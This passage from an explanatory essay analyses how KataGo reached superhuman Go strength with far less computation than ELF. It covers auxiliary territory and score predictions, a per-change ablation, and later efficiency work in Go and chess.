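KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move. The program never uses this prediction to play. Wu added it so that the network would learn features of the position that also help with its main task. He took the idea from DarkForest, which had predicted future moves when learning from human games. In the loss function, he gave this prediction 15% of the weight of the main one.

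#### Predicting territory and score

If a program loses a game because it misjudged one corner, AlphaZero's method tells it only that it lost. The network has to work out from many such games which part of the board was responsible. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end, which adds this term to the loss:

$$-\frac{1.5}{b^2}\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

Here $b$ is the width of the board, $l$ runs over its points and $p$ over the two players. The value $o$ is 1 if that player ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it. The network's prediction of $o$ is $\hat{o}$. If the network gave White a 10% chance of owning a point that White eventually owns, the point contributes −log 0.1 = 2.3 before weighting, compared with 0.1 if it gave White a 90% chance. The large errors are concentrated in the corner that the network predicted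 wrongly.

The network also predicts the final score, with one term that rewards the exact margin and another that gives credit for coming close. CGI's developers had tried similar predictions when training on existing games, and their program became slightly stronger. In KataGo, the extra predictions still helped when the network was approaching professional strength.

To learn who owns each point, KataGo has to finish its training games instead of resigning. It saves time by searching less once one side is almost certain to lose, and it records fewer of those positions. Finishing games also avoids the false resignations that distorted the start of ELF's final run.

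#### Telling the network about Go

Wu restored some hand-made inputs of the kind AlphaGo Zero had dropped. They mark groups with few liberties (the empty points next to a group), stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, and areas that are safe however often the opponent moves there. He also made two small changes that end finished games sooner. KataGo still received no human games or advice on strategy, but it did not have to discover how ladders work.

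### How much each change saved

Wu removed one of the six changes at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. He then measured how much sooner the complete program reached each reduced version's final strength.

| Removed change | Elo after about two days | Speed-up from including it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Varying the playouts | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and corrected record | 1,276 | 1.25 |
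| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting territory and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and optimisations | 1,168 | 1.55 |

These ratings use a different scale from the comparison with ELF. If the speed-ups are independent, multiplying them gives the total:

$$1.37 \times 1.25 \times 1.60 \times 1.30 \times 1.65 \times 1.55 \approx 9.1$$

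The changes that don't depend on Go account for a factor of 3.6, and the two Go-specific changes account for a factor of 2.6. No single idea was decisive. Multiplying the factors gives only a rough estimate of the total saving, since two changes that fix the same weakness would save less together than their separate factors suggest.

Wu's tests account for a factor of 9.1 in the 50-fold reduction in computation, which leaves a factor of about 5.5. He thinks 9.1 is probably too low because several changes were becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation, but he couldn't afford to rebuild a system with thousands of GPUs to check. His tests also didn't measure the benefit of starting with small networks, because every version started with them.

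ELF may have used some of its extra computation to finish sooner. When 2,000 GPUs play at once, a large share of the games comes from older, weaker versions of the network. A smaller system takes longer but can make better use of each game. Facebook also wanted to reproduce DeepMind's results and had no reason to minimize the computation. The factor of fifty is therefore a comparison of two complete projects with different aims, and only part of it is due to Wu's ideas.

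### What rivals could have saved in 2017

Some of these savings were available when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. In 2015, DarkForest's developers had described predicting future moves, and AlphaGo Fan had used hand-made inputs. By Wu's factors, those two changes together would have halved the computation. A run like ELF's would still have taken 37 GPU-years, far too much for a hobbyist.

The ideas behind two more changes were public by then. CGI's developers had posted their paper on territory prediction in May 2017, and a paper on giving image-recognition networks a view of the whole picture appeared in September. Using these ideas in self-play was a further step, and as far as Wu knows, KataGo was the first program to publicly use territory prediction in Go self-play. By Wu's factors, adding both changes would have cut a run like ELF's to about 14 GPU-years, but a rival would first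 have had to discover that they helped.

Wu himself devised the remaining two changes, mixing fast and full searches and correcting the record of forced playouts. He had used global pooling and territory prediction in earlier experiments with networks trained on professional games before bringing them to KataGo, so the work behind KataGo began before its first run.

KataGo also benefited from earlier replications. Wu took several search rules from Leela Zero, along with the practice of enlarging the network during training. An experiment posted on Leela Zero's discussion pages helped guide his choice of playouts, and another setting came from SAI. ELF and Leela Zero had published their networks, so he could measure his progress against superhuman opponents from the start, which no rival could do with AlphaGo.

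He also needed a fair amount of hardware. Jane Street supported the early runs and the experiments behind them. The ten comparison runs in the paper would have taken about 1.1 GPU-years if each used 20 GPUs, almost as much as the main run. Tests that reached the same strength with ELF's method would have needed many times more computation. Each improvement reduced the computation needed to test the next one, an advantage that nobody had in October 2017.

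Wu tuned his new settings only roughly. He could do only a few test runs, so he mostly guessed the weights of the extra predictions, and the guesses worked well. This is further evidence that rivals didn't need DeepMind's exact settings.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (Cazenave, 2020) reports that Rémi Coulom, the developer of Crazy Stone, also reached superhuman level with limited hardware. His program, Crazy Zero, also learned to predict territory, which the paper says made learning considerably faster. The paper gives no hardware figures or dates, so we can't use Crazy Zero to confirm how much less computation KataGo needed, but Coulom's success makes it unlikely that KataGo's was a fluke.

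A shortage of GPUs held back groups that followed DeepMind's method, but KataGo showed that a group with less hardware could reach superhuman strength by improving the method. No rival is known to have had a method that needed much less computation in 2017. More hardware could still produce a result sooner. Facebook used roughly 100 times as much computation as Wu's February run and released its superhuman program ten months before he released his.

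### KataGo since 2019

Wu's third major run, from December 2019 to June 2020, overtook the June 2019 network in 12 to 14 days. According to the training history, it learned an estimated 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently. The full run took 157 days of training on up to about 46 GPUs, or some 18 GPU-years, a quarter of what Facebook used for ELF.

The final 20-block network rated more than 700 Elo above its 2019 predecessor, and KataGo's largest network rated about 1,000 above that predecessor. Leela Zero's last networks would rate very roughly 500 to 650 points below KataGo's largest. These figures assume equal playouts, which favours large networks, and come mainly from games among KataGo's own versions, so they show the direction of progress more reliably than its size.

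On 28 November 2020 the KataGo project opened its training to volunteers, as Leela Zero had done. By autumn 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,520 people had contributed 106 million training games, about 25 times as many as in the June 2019 run. In one week that autumn, only 62 people contributed games, and one of them produced 38% of the week's 408,000. The group averaged about 58,000 games a day, almost exactly Leela Zero's rate in November 2017, but with much stronger networks.

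The project is still changing its methods. In July 2026 it released its first official version to support transformer networks, and in late August it began using them for self-play. On its site, the project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the new networks.

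KataGo today is far stronger than the version that beat ELF, although specially trained opponents have continued to find weaknesses in it. It is hard to say how much stronger, because the ratings on KataGo's site come only from games between KataGo networks and, according to the site, may be slightly inflated. By 2024 KataGo was winning more than 80% or 90% of its games against various older programs, even when those programs had much more computing power.

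### Cheaper self-play elsewhere

KataGo's methods probably also use more computation than necessary. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) started many self-play games from positions saved during earlier games and searches. These games are shorter, so the program gets more results to learn from, and it sees more late positions. On a 9 by 9 board, the program learned faster this way than with either AlphaZero's method or KataGo's way of varying its starting positions. Adding KataGo's other techniques made learning faster still. Nobody has shown that the gain carries over to the full-size board.

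*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) tested which of Wu's ideas work in chess. Braun trained a program from random play for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs, about 0.05 GPU-years, during which it played 3.25 million games against itself. With 100,000 playouts per move, it slightly outscored Stockfish 13, a leading chess program, which was limited to 200,000 positions per move. Braun estimates the program's rating at 3,251, but the scale is specific to these restricted matches, so the result doesn't show that it equalled AlphaZero.

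Braun kept forced playouts, global pooling, growing networks and a version of predicting the next move. He dropped the mixture of fast and full searches. The fast searches took 43% of the search effort, and the program discarded most of what they found. Chess games are shorter than Go games and often have clearer outcomes, so game results are less scarce. Some of KataGo's efficiency therefore came from techniques that suit long games like Go, even when they don't use its rules.

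Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, went further and removed search from training altogether. Their program, QZero, learned Go from scratch in five months on seven consumer graphics cards. Because QZero didn't search during training, one card was enough to play the games and the other six trained the network, whereas AlphaZero used most of its processors to play games.

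Liu and Wang describe QZero as comparable to AlphaGo, by which they mean AlphaGo's network playing without search. They put that network at about 2,200 Elo, but DeepMind's 2016 paper gives only 1,517 for the policy network alone. The paper's closest figure is 2,177, for a version that searched but used no rollouts. QZero settled at 5 dan on an online server, which Liu and Wang convert to between 2,000 and 2,100 Elo, compared with 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals.

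QZero was still improving when it was tested, and adding search during play would make it stronger. But it had already used about 2.9 GPU-years, whereas KataGo had reached strong professional level after 0.1 GPU-years, though on faster cards.
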